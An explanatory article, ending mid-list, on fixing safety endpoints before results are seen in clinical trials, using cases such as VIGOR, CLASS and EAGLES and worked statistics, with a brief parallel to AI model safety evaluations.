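# Fixing safety endpoints before results are seen, in clinical trials and AI evaluations

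## What a safety endpoint is and why it is fixed before results are known

A safety endpoint is a measure of harm, with a stated method of analysis, that researchers use to judge whether a product is safe enough. In a drug trial it might be the share of patients who develop a bleeding ulcer within a year. In a test of an AI model it might be the share of dangerous requests that the model fulfils. Researchers commit to the measure in writing before they see results because most harms can be counted in several ways, and the counts often disagree. Someone who chooses a count after seeing the results can pick the one that makes the product look safest.

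Most of the vocabulary comes from drug regulation, especially from the ICH E9 guidance. Regulators and drug-industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on it through the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the American text as *International Conference on Harmonisation; Guidance on Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials; Availability* (1998).

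### The parts of a controlled trial

In a controlled trial, investigators compare at least two groups of people. One group receives the new treatment and another receives a comparator, which may be an existing drug or a placebo (an inactive imitation). Investigators assign people to the groups at random. This randomisation tends to make the groups alike in everything except the treatment, so a later difference between them is due to either the treatment or luck. The sponsor is the organisation responsible for the trial, which in drug development is usually the manufacturer.

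The celecoxib long term arthritis safety study, or CLASS, is a good example because its main question was about harm. Celecoxib is a painkiller. Older anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen can injure the stomach, and the hope was that celecoxib would do so less often. The investigators enrolled 8,059 patients with arthritis and randomised 7,968 of them, according to *Haemoglobin decreases in NSAID users over time*, a later analysis of the trial. About half took celecoxib, a quarter took ibuprofen and a quarter took diclofenac, another older drug, for up to 15 months. The investigators counted predefined, adjudicated events in the upper digestive tract. Adjudication means that reviewers who do not know a patient's group decide whether each reported event fits the definition.

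An adverse event is any unwanted medical occurrence during a trial, whether or not the treatment caused it. A patient who trips and breaks a wrist while taking the trial drug has had an adverse event. An adverse reaction is one that the drug did cause, but a single case rarely shows whether the drug was the cause. Evans (2011), in *Adverse effects*, names randomisation as the main tool for finding out. If forty people taking the drug break a wrist and ten do in a comparison group of the same size, the drug comes under suspicion. For this reason, investigators following ICH E9 report all adverse events, including those they believe are coincidental. Evans adds that nobody can list every adverse effect beforehand, so a safety endpoint covers only the harms that someone thought to include.

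An endpoint is an outcome measured in a defined way, with a stated analysis, that answers one of the study's questions. (E9 mostly uses the word "variable" for the same thing.) The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) describes three ranks of endpoint for trials that test whether a drug works. The primary endpoint is the basis for concluding that the study met its objective, and it normally determines how many participants the trial needs. Secondary endpoints support the primary one or show further effects. All other endpoints are exploratory, which means they are useful for research and for new hypotheses but generally not for conclusions. Rank does not always follow importance. For example, investigators may make death a secondary endpoint because they expect too few deaths for a reliable comparison.

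Investigators record these decisions in two documents. The protocol, written before the trial starts, sets out the study's design, endpoints and conduct. The statistical analysis plan explains in more technical detail how the statisticians will compute and test each endpoint, and they may finish it later. Many investigators also enter their endpoints in a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which dates each entry. Pre-registration means depositing a plan in a time-stamped record before the results are known.

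Blinding keeps people from knowing which treatment each participant received. In a double-blind trial, neither the participants nor the staff who treat and assess them know. Unblinding happens when those running or analysing the study learn which results belong to which group. ICH E9 recommends formally recording when the statisticians finalised the analysis plan and when they broke the blind. They should finalise the plan before they break the blind.

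*Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*, which compared many randomised trials, linked a lack of blinding among participants and health care providers to estimates of harm that were 32% too low on average, an error that favours the sponsor. The link held for both objective and subjective outcomes. However, it is a correlation between trials, and earlier studies of benefits found either that unblinded trials exaggerated subjective benefits or that blinding had no effect.

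Researchers disagree about when an endpoint must be fixed to count as "pre-specified". Some use the word for anything they settled before unblinding, even if the trial had been running for years. *COMPare*, a study of how researchers answered criticism of 58 misreported trials, describes one team that defended its endpoints this way. *COMPare* responds that CONSORT, the reporting standard for trials, requires researchers to declare and explain any change to outcomes after the trial began, including changes made while the blind was intact. Those changes are far less suspect than changes made with the results in view.

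### Confirmatory and exploratory work

ICH E9 distinguishes confirmatory trials from exploratory ones. In a confirmatory trial, investigators state their hypotheses in advance and then test them. In an exploratory trial, they may choose hypotheses after looking at the data. Exploratory trials add to the evidence but cannot serve as formal proof that a drug works. A trial can include both confirmatory and exploratory analyses, in which case the protocol should label each one. Only analyses planned in the protocol or its amendments count as confirmatory.

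Endpoints are fixed in advance because the result of a significance test is correct for a comparison chosen without regard to the data. The test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment did nothing. If an analyst looks at results for ulcers, bleeding, anaemia and hospital admissions, and reports ulcers because ulcers came out well, chance had four opportunities to produce a favourable result. In practice the number of opportunities is unknown, because nobody recorded which other results the analyst would have been happy to report.

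E9 states, "Redefinition of the primary variable after unblinding will almost always be unacceptable". Its reason is that the resulting biases are difficult to assess. This objection applies even to an honest analyst with a good medical reason for the new definition, because the analyst cannot show how much the results influenced the choice. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a literature review, explains that readers of the published paper also cannot tell whether the headline result reflects the original hypothesis or an outcome that someone selected once several results were in.

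Most confirmatory trials test whether a drug works, so the primary endpoint is usually a measure of benefit. E9 expressly allows a safety variable as the primary endpoint, such as an adverse event, a laboratory value or a heart-rhythm measurement. It also says a sponsor who claims that a drug is safer than a rival should support the claim with confirmatory evidence, much as for a claim of benefit. CLASS was a trial that tested such a safety claim.

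Such trials are a minority. The range of possible harms is very large, and many are rare, so E9 describes conclusive safety findings from confirmatory trials as the exception. Most trial evidence about harm comes from studies designed and sized to measure benefit. In those studies, the safety analysis is largely descriptive, and the analyst has more freedom to choose what to emphasise.

### The arithmetic of choosing among endpoints

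The FDA's 2022 guidance shows how testing more endpoints raises the chance of a false finding of benefit. Statisticians usually accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference where none exists, split evenly between the two directions, so a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on a single endpoint. With two independent endpoints, the chance that it appears beneficial on neither is 0.975 × 0.975, or about 95%. If success on either endpoint is enough, the chance of a false finding of benefit therefore doubles to about 5%.

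If *k* independent endpoints are each tested at a 2.5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.975^*k*, or about 7% for three endpoints and 22% for ten. Statisticians call this the multiplicity problem. Testing one outcome at several time points, at several doses or in several subgroups inflates the error in the same way. The inflation is smaller when endpoints are correlated, as they generally are in one group of patients.

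Running many tests is a problem when it allows someone to choose the most favourable result, according to *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002) from EMEA, the European medicines agency of the time. If a drug must succeed on every one of its primary endpoints, there is no such choice, and the error rate does not rise. In *Multiple secondary outcome analyses*, Parker and Weir (2022) argue against dismissing secondary results as merely exploratory. Making other comparisons does not raise the error rate of each single comparison, so a strong effect on a secondary outcome deserves attention. Their argument holds when a result is reported with all the others, but it does not help a reader who sees one result and does not know that there were nine others.

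### Why safety reverses the problem

Sponsors hope to find a significant difference in benefits, but usually not in harms. A Type I error, which is finding an effect that does not exist, therefore helps the sponsor when the outcome is a benefit. When the outcome is a harm, the error that usually helps is a Type II error, which is failing to find an effect that does exist. A study's power is its probability of detecting a real effect of a given size, and 80% is a common target.

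Suppose a drug damages the heart, and a trial has 80% power to detect the damage under one fixed definition. The trial will miss the harm one time in five. If the analyst instead has three independent definitions, each with 80% power, the chance that all three detect the harm is 0.8³, or about 51%. That leaves a 49% chance that at least one shows no significant harm. An analyst who is free to pick the definition after seeing the results can therefore report "no significant increase" for a harmful drug about half the time.

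The FDA applies the same multiplication to trials in which a drug must show a benefit on two endpoints. If the endpoints are independent and each has 80% power, the trial succeeds only 64% of the time even when the drug works on both. Similarly, a real harm is more likely to be missed if it must show up under every definition before it is reported.

| Independent endpoints or definitions | At least one falsely favours a useless drug | At least one misses a real harm (80% power each) |
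|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 20% |
| 2 | 5% | 36% |
| 3 | 7% | 49% |
| 5 | 12% | 67% |
| 10 | 22% | 89% |

The right-hand column overstates what happens in practice, because real definitions share events. "Heart attack", "fatal heart attack" and "heart attack or stroke" count many of the same patients, so a trial that misses the harm under one definition will tend to miss it under the others too. If the three test results had a correlation of 0.5, the 49% would fall to about 39%, and if the definitions were identical, to 20%. The analyst would still start from a much higher chance than with benefits, because a single fixed test misses a real harm far more often than it falsely shows a benefit.

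Correcting for multiple tests makes a trial more likely to miss a real harm. To limit false positives across ten tests, a statistician can apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by ten and so tests each result at 0.5%. If a trial had 80% power to detect a harm, the correction cuts that power to about 50%. EMEA therefore calls adjustment "counterproductive" where investigators run many tests simply to flag possible risks. ICH E9 says adjustment is appropriate when investigators test hypotheses about safety, but adds that the Type II error is usually of more concern. It also states a preference for confidence intervals, which give the range of effects compatible with the data and so show when a trial was too small to rule out much.

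*Tree-temporal scan statistics for safety signal detection in vaccine clinical trials* cites these positions as a sign that regulators lack consensus. Some of the disagreement disappears once we consider what the sponsor wants the endpoint to show. In CLASS, the sponsor hoped to show a significant difference, with fewer stomach injuries than on the older drugs. That is effectively a claim of benefit, so the arithmetic for benefits applies. EMEA treats a safety variable used this way like any primary measure of efficacy, and the FDA applies its 2022 advice to safety outcomes that investigators formally test. The reversed arithmetic applies to the more common case, in which the sponsor hopes to report finding no harm.

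In *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred*, Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues (2019) tested whether researchers in behavioural ecology favour null results when those results suit them. Experimenters often check that their randomised groups did not differ at the start in a nuisance variable such as body size. A significant difference is unwelcome because reviewers may hold it against the experiment. Chance alone should produce one in at least 5% of articles, or 12.5 of the 250 they examined, but they found only four. They also expected a cluster of results just past the significance cut-off if researchers had adjusted their data until a difference lost significance, but found none. They thought it more likely that researchers had left unwelcome tests unreported, though they could not rule out manipulation. Behavioural ecology is very different from drug safety, where sponsors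 have much more at stake, so the study is best read as evidence that the temptation to favour convenient null results is real.

### Four ways to move an endpoint

An analyst who has seen the results can alter a safety endpoint in four different ways.

Investigators can drop a safety endpoint by measuring a harm and then leaving it out of the published paper. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review, cites an analysis of 192 randomised drug trials in which only 46% of publications gave the frequency of the specific toxic effects that made patients stop treatment. Some of these omissions may not have been deliberate. A reader can find a dropped endpoint by comparing the paper with the trial's registry entry, if the endpoint was registered.

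An analyst can keep an endpoint's name but change its definition by changing which events count, over what period, or in which patients. In a 15-month trial, an analyst could count ulcers at six months or at twelve, and *Reporting bias in medical research* lists the choice among time points as one form of selective reporting. Jüni, Rutjes and Dieppe (2002) criticized the analysis of CLASS, a trial published in September 2000. In *Are selective COX 2 inhibitors superior to traditional non steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs?*, they argued that an adequate analysis might not support the claim of greater safety. Such a change is harder to spot than an omission because the term "ulcer complications" looks the same in a plan and in a paper, whatever the time window.

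Researchers can change an endpoint's rank after seeing the results. They move a primary endpoint that came out badly to the secondary or exploratory endpoints and put a more favorable result in its place. The paper may still report every number, but its conclusion now rests on the more favorable result, and a harm listed as exploratory doesn't affect it.

**Changing the threshold** means raising the amount of harm that would count as too much, while keeping the measure and its rank the same. In many safety trials this amount is the non-inferiority margin, the excess of harm that the study must rule out to show that the product is acceptably safe. A drug that fails against a strict margin can pass against a looser one with the same data.

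The second and fourth moves are easy to confuse when a definition contains a cut-off. How far a patient's haemoglobin must fall to count as an event is part of the definition, whereas the number of extra events that is tolerable is the threshold. Researchers may be tempted to adjust either one once they see the results. Publishing endpoints that differ from the planned ones without disclosing the change is called outcome switching, whichever of the moves produced the difference.

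AI evaluations involve the same choices: which dangerous behaviours to report, what counts as an instance of each, which test to base the conclusion on, and what score is too high. A developer who makes these choices after seeing the scores can likewise pick the options that give a reassuring answer.

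## Defining a single safety outcome precisely

A protocol that merely names a safety endpoint, such as "heart attack", leaves the analyst free to choose among several counts. To remove the choice, investigators have to write down:

- the event, with the diagnostic criteria that a case must meet
- how cases come to light (routine scans, questions at visits, or whatever patients happen to report) and who decides whether a case qualifies
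- the time window, with a start and an end for every patient
- which patients count, and in which group
- what happens to the count when a patient stops the treatment or switches to another
- the summary measure that compares the groups, such as a ratio of risks or a difference in risks

*When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed after Initiation* (Evans, 2007) gives the example of a trial of a drug's effect on immune function over 24 weeks, with "CD4 count" as its endpoint. CD4 cells are white blood cells that help direct the immune response. The endpoint could mean the count at week 24, the change since the start, whether the count doubled, or whether it rose by at least 50 cells. A patient who goes from 20 cells to 45 meets the doubling criterion but not the 50-cell one, while the reverse is true of a patient who goes from 400 to 460. The drug could therefore succeed under one definition and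 fail under another, even though both fit the protocol.

### Eight definitions of one harm

Kahan and Jairath (2018), in *Outcome pre-specification requires sufficient detail to guard against outcome switching*, measured how much a trial's result can change when its outcome is loosely worded. They reanalysed TRIGGER, which randomised whole hospitals to one of two transfusion policies for patients with acute bleeding from the upper digestive tract. Doctors gave red blood cells when a patient's haemoglobin fell below 10 grams per decilitre under the liberal policy, or below 8 under the restrictive policy.

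The main clinical outcome was further bleeding, which could be defined in eight ways, depending on three choices with two options each. It could cover only bleeding that stopped and restarted, or also bleeding that persisted through the first examination. Doctors might have to see the bleeding directly, for example through an endoscope, or be allowed to infer it from symptoms. The count could end when the patient left hospital or on day 28.

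| Bleeding that counts | How doctors establish it | Window | Restrictive | Liberal | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted | Seen | In hospital | 3 | 14 | 0.23 (0.11–0.50) |
| Restarted | Seen | 28 days | 7 | 21 | 0.39 (0.20–0.76) |
| Restarted | Seen or inferred | In hospital | 8 | 21 | 0.46 (0.22–0.98) |
| Restarted or persistent | Seen | 28 days | 13 | 31 | 0.50 (0.32–0.78) |
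| Restarted or persistent | Seen | In hospital | 9 | 24 | 0.54 (0.22–1.33) |
| Restarted | Seen or inferred | 28 days | 17 | 32 | 0.58 (0.39–0.86) |
| Restarted or persistent | Seen or inferred | 28 days | 27 | 42 | 0.83 (0.50–1.37) |
| Restarted or persistent | Seen or inferred | In hospital | 18 | 31 | 0.94 (0.37–2.40) |

The odds of an event are the number of patients who had it divided by the number who did not. An odds ratio below 1 here means less further bleeding under the restrictive policy. The restrictive group had roughly 400 patients and the liberal group had just over 500. The odds ratios are adjusted for differences between patients and between hospitals, so they do not exactly match what the raw counts would give.

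The trial's own definition, in the fourth row, gave a clear result. Ending that count at discharge instead of day 28 barely changes the odds ratio (0.54 instead of 0.50), but the interval then includes 1, so the result is no longer significant. Someone defending liberal transfusion could have chosen any of three definitions that show no significant difference in further bleeding, while someone who favoured the restrictive policy could have claimed a reduction of three-quarters. All eight estimates still point the same way. This is a single trial designed mainly to test feasibility, so the spread in other trials may be smaller or larger.

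### Patients who stop the treatment

Many patients in a long trial stop taking the drug. VIGOR compared the painkiller rofecoxib (sold as Vioxx) with the older drug naproxen in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Bombardier, Laine and colleagues report in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (2000) that about 29% of them stopped early, although the median follow-up was only nine months. If the plan has no rule for such patients, the analyst has to make one up later.

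FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), an addendum to ICH E9, deals with this through the estimand, a precise description of the treatment effect that a trial sets out to estimate. The addendum covers safety as well as benefit. An estimand specifies the treatments, the population, the variable recorded for each patient, the summary measure and how to treat intercurrent events. These are events after the start of treatment that change what later measurements mean or whether they can exist, such as stopping the drug, adding another drug or dying. Leaving the study is not an intercurrent event. It creates a gap in the data that the statisticians must handle separately, whereas a patient who stops the drug but keeps attending visits still supplies data.

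It describes five strategies. Suppose a woman takes a new painkiller for three months, stops because it upsets her stomach, and has a bleeding ulcer two months later.

- Under a treatment policy strategy, her ulcer counts. The question is what happens to people who start the drug, whether or not they keep taking it.
- Under a while-on-treatment strategy, it does not count, because she was no longer taking the drug.
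- Under a composite variable strategy, stopping because of toxicity is itself a bad outcome, so she has an event at month three.
- Under a hypothetical strategy, the statistician estimates what would have happened if she had continued. The FDA doubts that this is a useful question about people who stopped because of an adverse reaction.
- Under a principal stratum strategy, the question concerns only people who would be able to tolerate the drug, and she is not one of them.

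For safety, the first two strategies matter most, and both can hide harm. A while-on-treatment count misses damage that appears late, and it can mislead when one group stops treatment sooner than the other. The FDA therefore wants it reported with figures on when patients stopped. A treatment policy count includes a long period when people in both groups are taking neither drug. This makes the groups look more alike, which makes it easier for a sponsor to show that a drug is no worse than its rival. Investigators can specify both counts in advance and state which one they will base their conclusion on.

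VIGOR's investigators followed patients to the end of the study even if they had stopped the drug, but the primary analysis included only stomach events during treatment or within 14 days of stopping. Li reported in the FDA's statistical review of the trial, *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee*, that this rule excluded 16 possible events, six on rofecoxib and ten on naproxen. Bombardier and colleagues found much the same result when they included later events.

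For other harms, 14 days may be too short. APPROVe, a trial of rofecoxib against placebo in 2,587 patients, used the same limit for adverse events. Treatment ended early because of cardiovascular harm, and the investigators then tried to follow all the patients for at least another year. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008) reports more cardiovascular events in the former rofecoxib group during that year. The excess was not statistically significant, but it was compatible with a risk that lasts well beyond the last dose.

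### Coding and grouping adverse events

Doctors at trial sites describe adverse events in their own words, and coders convert each description into a standard term. Coders today usually use MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, which ICH developed and which has five levels of terms. A coder matches the doctor's words, say "heart attack", to one of more than 80,000 lowest-level terms. Each lowest-level term belongs to a preferred term, here "myocardial infarction", and safety tables usually list preferred terms. Preferred terms are grouped into high-level terms, then high-level group terms, and finally 27 system organ classes, such as cardiac disorders.

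The same kind of event can be coded in several parts of MedDRA. "Acute myocardial infarction" is a separate preferred term. If the doctor wrote only "chest pain", the case goes under general disorders. If the doctor recorded only a raised level of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, it goes under investigations. Standardised MedDRA queries are ready-made lists of terms for gathering such cases. Many have a narrow version, limited to terms that very probably indicate the condition, and a broad version that adds vaguer ones. A plan should name the query, its version and the dictionary release, since MedDRA changes twice a year. Coding can also give a serious harm a mild name. In Study 329, an antidepressant trial in adolescents, suicidal behaviour appeared as "emotional lability".

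The way event terms are grouped can change which treatment group appears to have done better. Merck's briefing document for FDA advisers, *VIOXX Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research Study (VIGOR)* (2001), includes two trials of rofecoxib against placebo in about 2,090 older people with early Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment. Heart attacks were listed under three terms, which together gave 9 cases on rofecoxib and 12 on placebo. A separate line for "coronary artery disease" listed 7 serious events on rofecoxib and 3 on placebo. Adding these gives 16 on rofecoxib and at most 15 on placebo, since some placebo patients appear on more than one line. Both differences are well within chance.

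Splitting a harm among several terms can make a significant result disappear. Suppose 24 of 1,000 patients on a drug have heart attacks, against 8 of 1,000 on the comparator. The risk ratio is 2.4% divided by 0.8%, or 3.0. The uncertainty depends mainly on the number of events. The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is

√(1/24 − 1/1,000 + 1/8 − 1/1,000) ≈ 0.41.

To get the 95% interval, we divide and multiply 3.0 by e^(1.96 × 0.41), or about 2.2. The interval, about 1.35 to 6.65, excludes 1, so the increase is statistically significant.

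Now suppose the coders spread these cases evenly over four terms, so that each term has 6 cases against 2. Every ratio is still 3.0, but the standard error doubles to about 0.82 and each interval runs from about 0.6 to 15. The safety table has four lines, and none shows a significant difference. If the published paper lists only events that affected at least 1% of patients, as many papers do, it omits all four, because no term applies to more than 0.6% of the drug group.

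Grouping too broadly can hide the same harm. If another 200 patients in each group had ordinary chest pain and the analyst counted them with the heart attacks, the totals would be 224 and 208. The ratio would fall to 1.08, with an interval from about 0.91 to 1.27.

In VIGOR, the cardiovascular harm was large enough to survive very different groupings. Li counted patients with serious cardiovascular events in three ways:

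- Adjudicators confirmed events involving blood clots in 45 patients on rofecoxib and 19 on naproxen, a risk ratio of 2.37.
- Doctors at the trial sites had suspected such events in 64 and 32 patients, a ratio of 2.0.
- Serious cardiovascular events of any kind affected 111 and 50 patients, a ratio of 2.22.

For heart attacks alone the ratio was about 5, but it rested on only 24 cases.

### Two time windows that favoured the drug

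VIGOR's investigators thoroughly defined its primary endpoint, injury to the stomach and upper gut. They took less care over heart attacks. They knew that naproxen, like aspirin, hinders clotting and that rofecoxib does not, so a difference in heart attacks between the two drugs was plausible. Independent committees reviewed the cardiovascular events, but according to Bombardier and colleagues, the study design included no separate analysis of them.

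The count of cardiovascular events ended on 10 February 2000, while the count of stomach events continued for another month. The earlier date excluded heart attacks in three more patients, all in the rofecoxib group. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the trial in November 2000 without them. The journal's editors later gave both counts in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005). Up to the cut-off, there were 17 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen, a relative risk of 4.25 (95% interval 1.39 to 17.37). With the other three included, there were 20 and 4, a relative risk of 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13). A company memorandum showed that at least two of the authors knew of the three cases more than four months before publication.

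Merck (2005) replied that the three heart attacks came after a pre-specified cut-off, that it had disclosed them to the FDA in 2000, and that they did not materially change the article's conclusions. The authors who did not work for Merck also refused to issue a correction. Claire Bombardier told the Canadian Medical Association Journal (CMAJ, 2006) that Merck had set the earlier cut-off date before the events occurred, to leave time for adjudication. She added that journals at the time did not normally report cut-off dates.

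The authors were largely right about the arithmetic, since rofecoxib looked harmful under either window and the two intervals overlap almost entirely. The extra cases mattered more for a claim about who was at risk. The article had reported no significant difference among patients who had no medical reason to take aspirin, which made the danger look confined to the 4% who did. Among patients without such a reason, the three cases raised the count from 9 against 4 to 12 against 4, and the relative risk from 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02) to 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78). The second interval still includes 1 but is much less reassuring.

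"Pre-specified" also overstates how early this cut-off was set. According to Bombardier, the data monitoring committee, which sees results by treatment group while a trial runs, had noticed a cardiovascular trend only weeks before the study closed. The committee did not tell the investigators, and Merck then chose the date while trying to follow the committee's recommendations. Thomas Schnitzer, another author, said in Pharm Exec's *Thought Leader Scientific Expression* that the committee had set the date. On either account, the date came before the three heart attacks but after someone had seen the trend. The article did not mention that the two counts ended on different days, so readers could not judge any of this.

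In CLASS, the celecoxib study, the window was six months, although treatment could last 15. CLASS was two trials, one against each of the older drugs, and both had finished before the September 2000 article appeared with only the six-month results. In that period, 11 patients on celecoxib had ulcer complications, against 20 on the older drugs. The complete figures, which became public when FDA advisers met in February 2001, were 17 and 21. After month six, there were six more cases on celecoxib and one more on the older drugs.

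About half the patients took celecoxib, so the risk ratio was roughly 0.55 at six months and 0.81 over the whole study. Neither ratio is statistically significant. The article's significant result came from counting ulcers that caused symptoms along with the complications.

The CLASS investigators replied that the later months were misleading. Many patients had stopped treatment by then, and those on diclofenac had often stopped because of stomach trouble, so the comparison group had lost the people most likely to develop ulcers. The concern is reasonable, and Li raised a similar one about VIGOR, where 9.2% of patients on naproxen and 6.6% on rofecoxib stopped because of digestive complaints. The problem was also foreseeable, since the older drugs were already known to upset the stomach. The CLASS investigators could have written a rule for these withdrawals into the protocols, but they shortened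 the window after the trials had ended.

### A completed specification

The middle column of the table below gives VIGOR's primary endpoint as its investigators defined it. The right-hand column illustrates how they might define heart attacks in a similar trial today.

| Element | Stomach events in VIGOR | Heart attacks in a similar trial |
|---|---|---|
| Event and criteria | Perforation, obstruction, bleeding or a symptomatic ulcer, each with listed evidence. Vomited blood counted if a health worker saw it. If only the patient reported it, doctors also had to find a likely source and signs of serious or recent bleeding. | Fatal or non-fatal heart attack: a rise in troponin with either chest symptoms or new changes on a heart tracing. For deaths before a blood test, evidence from a heart tracing or autopsy. |
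| Detection | Staff asked about symptoms at each visit and obtained medical records. | Staff ask at each visit. Any report under a listed set of dictionary terms, including "chest pain", triggers a request for hospital records. |
| Who decides | A blinded outside committee. | The same arrangement, with cardiologists. |
| Window | From randomisation to 14 days after the last dose. | From randomisation to the trial's closing date, which is the same for all outcomes. |
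| Patients | Everyone randomised, in the group assigned. | The same. |
| Stopping treatment | Later events did not count in the primary analysis. A second analysis included them. | Later events count. A second analysis ends 14 days after the last dose. |
| Summary measure | Relative risk from a Cox model, which compares the rates of first events over time, allowing for earlier ulcers or bleeding. | The same model, allowing for earlier heart disease, with a 95% interval. |

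Even this much detail leaves room for interpretation, such as what counts as a "new" change on a heart tracing. Kahan and Jairath suggest that investigators also publish, in advance, the computer code that will derive the final outcome from the trial's database. The code would fix how the analyst handles dates, missing entries and patients with more than one event, though doctors would still have to use their judgement at the bedside.

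## Combining outcomes in a composite endpoint

Heart attacks may be too rare in a trial to compare between groups, so investigators often count them together with other serious events in a composite endpoint. A participant has an event when any one of the endpoint's listed outcomes, called components, occurs.

The main benefit of a composite endpoint is a smaller trial. To have 80% power to detect a 30% increase in risk, a trial with two equal groups needs about 456 events in total (4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln 1.3)²). If 1% of participants have a heart attack, that takes about 45,600 people. If 3% have a heart attack, have a stroke or die, about 15,200 are enough. A composite also needs only one statistical test, so there is no need to correct for multiple tests. For harms, it combines events that might each look insignificant on separate lines of a safety table.

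A composite endpoint can reduce the number of participants a trial needs, but this assumes that the treatment raises the risk of every component by about the same proportion. The FDA adds that the components should be of similar clinical importance. Otherwise, a treatment can increase a grave outcome but still lower the total number of events by reducing a minor one.

Investigators usually count only each participant's first event. A man who has a heart attack in month three, has a stroke in month eight and dies in month ten contributes one event, at month three. A breakdown of first events by type can therefore understate deaths, as the FDA illustrates with RENAAL, a trial of the drug losartan in people with diabetic kidney disease. Its composite was death, end-stage kidney disease or a doubling of creatinine, a waste product that builds up as the kidneys fail. Of the first events, 52% were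 doublings of creatinine, 19% were end-stage disease and 29% were deaths. Patients whose creatinine doubled and who later died are counted only in the 52%. For this reason, the FDA also wants a separate count of each type of event, including those that followed another.

Some endpoints instead require a participant to meet several conditions together, and the FDA calls these multi-component endpoints. For example, a trial of islet-cell transplants for type 1 diabetes may count a patient as a responder only if long-term blood sugar is normal and episodes of low blood sugar have stopped. Adding a condition can reduce the number of participants who meet the endpoint but never increase it, whereas adding an event to a composite has the opposite effect. A composite can also contain a multi-component endpoint, as when a composite of death, stroke or heart attack counts a heart attack only if both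 a blood test and a heart tracing are abnormal.

### MACE and its changing list

The best-known composite is major adverse cardiovascular events (MACE). It often means cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke, but investigators choose their own list. Some count death from any cause, and some add hospital admission for angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart) or a repeat procedure to open an artery.

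The EXCEL and NOBLE trials both compared stents with bypass surgery for the same condition, but their composites counted different outcomes. EXCEL counted death, stroke and heart attack, including heart attacks caused by the procedure. NOBLE left out procedural heart attacks and added repeat procedures. According to the review *Beyond CABG vs. PCI* (2026), EXCEL found no significant difference in its composite at five years, while NOBLE found a 58% higher rate of events with stents. The trials also differed in their patients and stents, so the choice of outcomes may not fully explain the disagreement.

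Repeat procedures can easily account for most of the events in a composite. In a September 2016 editorial, *Periprocedural myocardial infarction in stent trials*, Cavalcante and Serruys put typical composite rates in stent trials at 6% to 8.5%. Repeat treatment of the same narrowing contributed 4 to 5 percentage points, heart attacks 2 to 3, and deaths only 0.5. The usual non-inferiority margin was 4.5 points, so a stent that doubled the death rate would raise the composite by half a point, far less than the margin allowed.

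### A composite for psychiatric harm

EAGLES was a trial of varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking. After the drug went on sale, doctors and patients reported suicidal thoughts, aggression and psychosis among people taking it. The FDA required a large safety trial and its strongest warning on the label. Anthenelli and colleagues randomised 8,144 smokers, about half of whom had a history of psychiatric illness, to varenicline, the antidepressant bupropion, nicotine patches or placebo. They published the results in the *Lancet* in 2016.

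Each of these harms was likely to be too rare for a useful comparison, so the investigators built a composite endpoint with 16 components. Twelve counted if moderate or severe: agitation, aggression, delusions, hallucinations, homicidal thoughts, mania, panic, paranoia, psychosis, suicidal thoughts, suicidal behaviour and suicide. The other four (anxiety, depression, hostility and "feeling abnormal") counted only if severe. Many people feel anxious or low when they give up nicotine, whichever treatment they take, and the stricter requirement excluded most of those cases.

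Among smokers without a psychiatric history, 1.3% of those on varenicline had an event, compared with 2.4% on placebo. Among those with such a history, 6.5% had an event on varenicline and 4.9% on placebo, a difference of 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 3.6). The FDA removed the warning in December 2016. The composite result was reasonably reassuring about psychiatric harm as a whole, but it provided little evidence about suicide, the most serious component, because only one participant died by suicide, and that person was taking placebo.

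### How unaffected events dilute a harm

The severity rule in EAGLES matters because events that the drug does not affect can hide a harm, as ordinary chest pain hid heart attacks in the earlier example of broad grouping. In a composite, such events can also determine whether a drug passes a safety limit. Suppose a trial has 10,000 people in each group, and death, heart attack or stroke occurs in 130 people on the drug and 100 on the comparator. The ratio is 1.30, and its logarithm has a standard error of about 0.133, so the 95% interval runs from just above 1.00 to about 1.69.

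Now suppose the analyst adds hospital admission for angina, which the drug does not affect, and this adds another 300 people to each group. The totals become 430 and 400. The ratio falls to 1.075, the standard error falls to about 0.069, and the interval runs from 0.94 to 1.23.

| | Drug | Comparator | Ratio | 95% interval | Upper limit below 1.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, heart attack or stroke | 130 | 100 | 1.30 | 1.00–1.69 | No |
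| The same, plus angina admissions | 430 | 400 | 1.075 | 0.94–1.23 | Yes |

If the sponsor has to show that the upper limit is below 1.3, a ceiling the FDA has used for diabetes drugs, the drug fails on the shorter list and passes on the longer one. Both results include the same 30 extra people who died or had a heart attack or stroke.

Dilution has this effect because the ceiling applies to a ratio. The difference in risk is 0.3 percentage points with either list. The angina admissions only add noise to that difference, raising the upper limit of its interval from about 0.6 points to 0.85, so a ceiling on the difference would be harder to pass with the longer list.

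### Redefining one component

An analyst can also change a composite by redefining a component while keeping the same list of components. Procedural heart attacks are especially open to this, because somebody has to decide how much injury counts as a heart attack. Placing a stent or operating on the heart injures some muscle, which raises the blood levels of troponin and of an enzyme called CK-MB. In a 2020 editorial, *How should procedure-related myocardial infarction be defined, and does it matter?*, Stone writes that modern tests can detect injury after 80% or more of procedures.

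ABSORB II, a trial that compared a dissolving scaffold with a metal stent, shows how wide the choice is. Its investigators took blood samples after the procedure from 97.8% of patients, so they could apply several definitions to the same people. Cavalcante and Serruys give the results:

- Troponin reached at least five times the upper limit of normal in 29.7% of the scaffold group.
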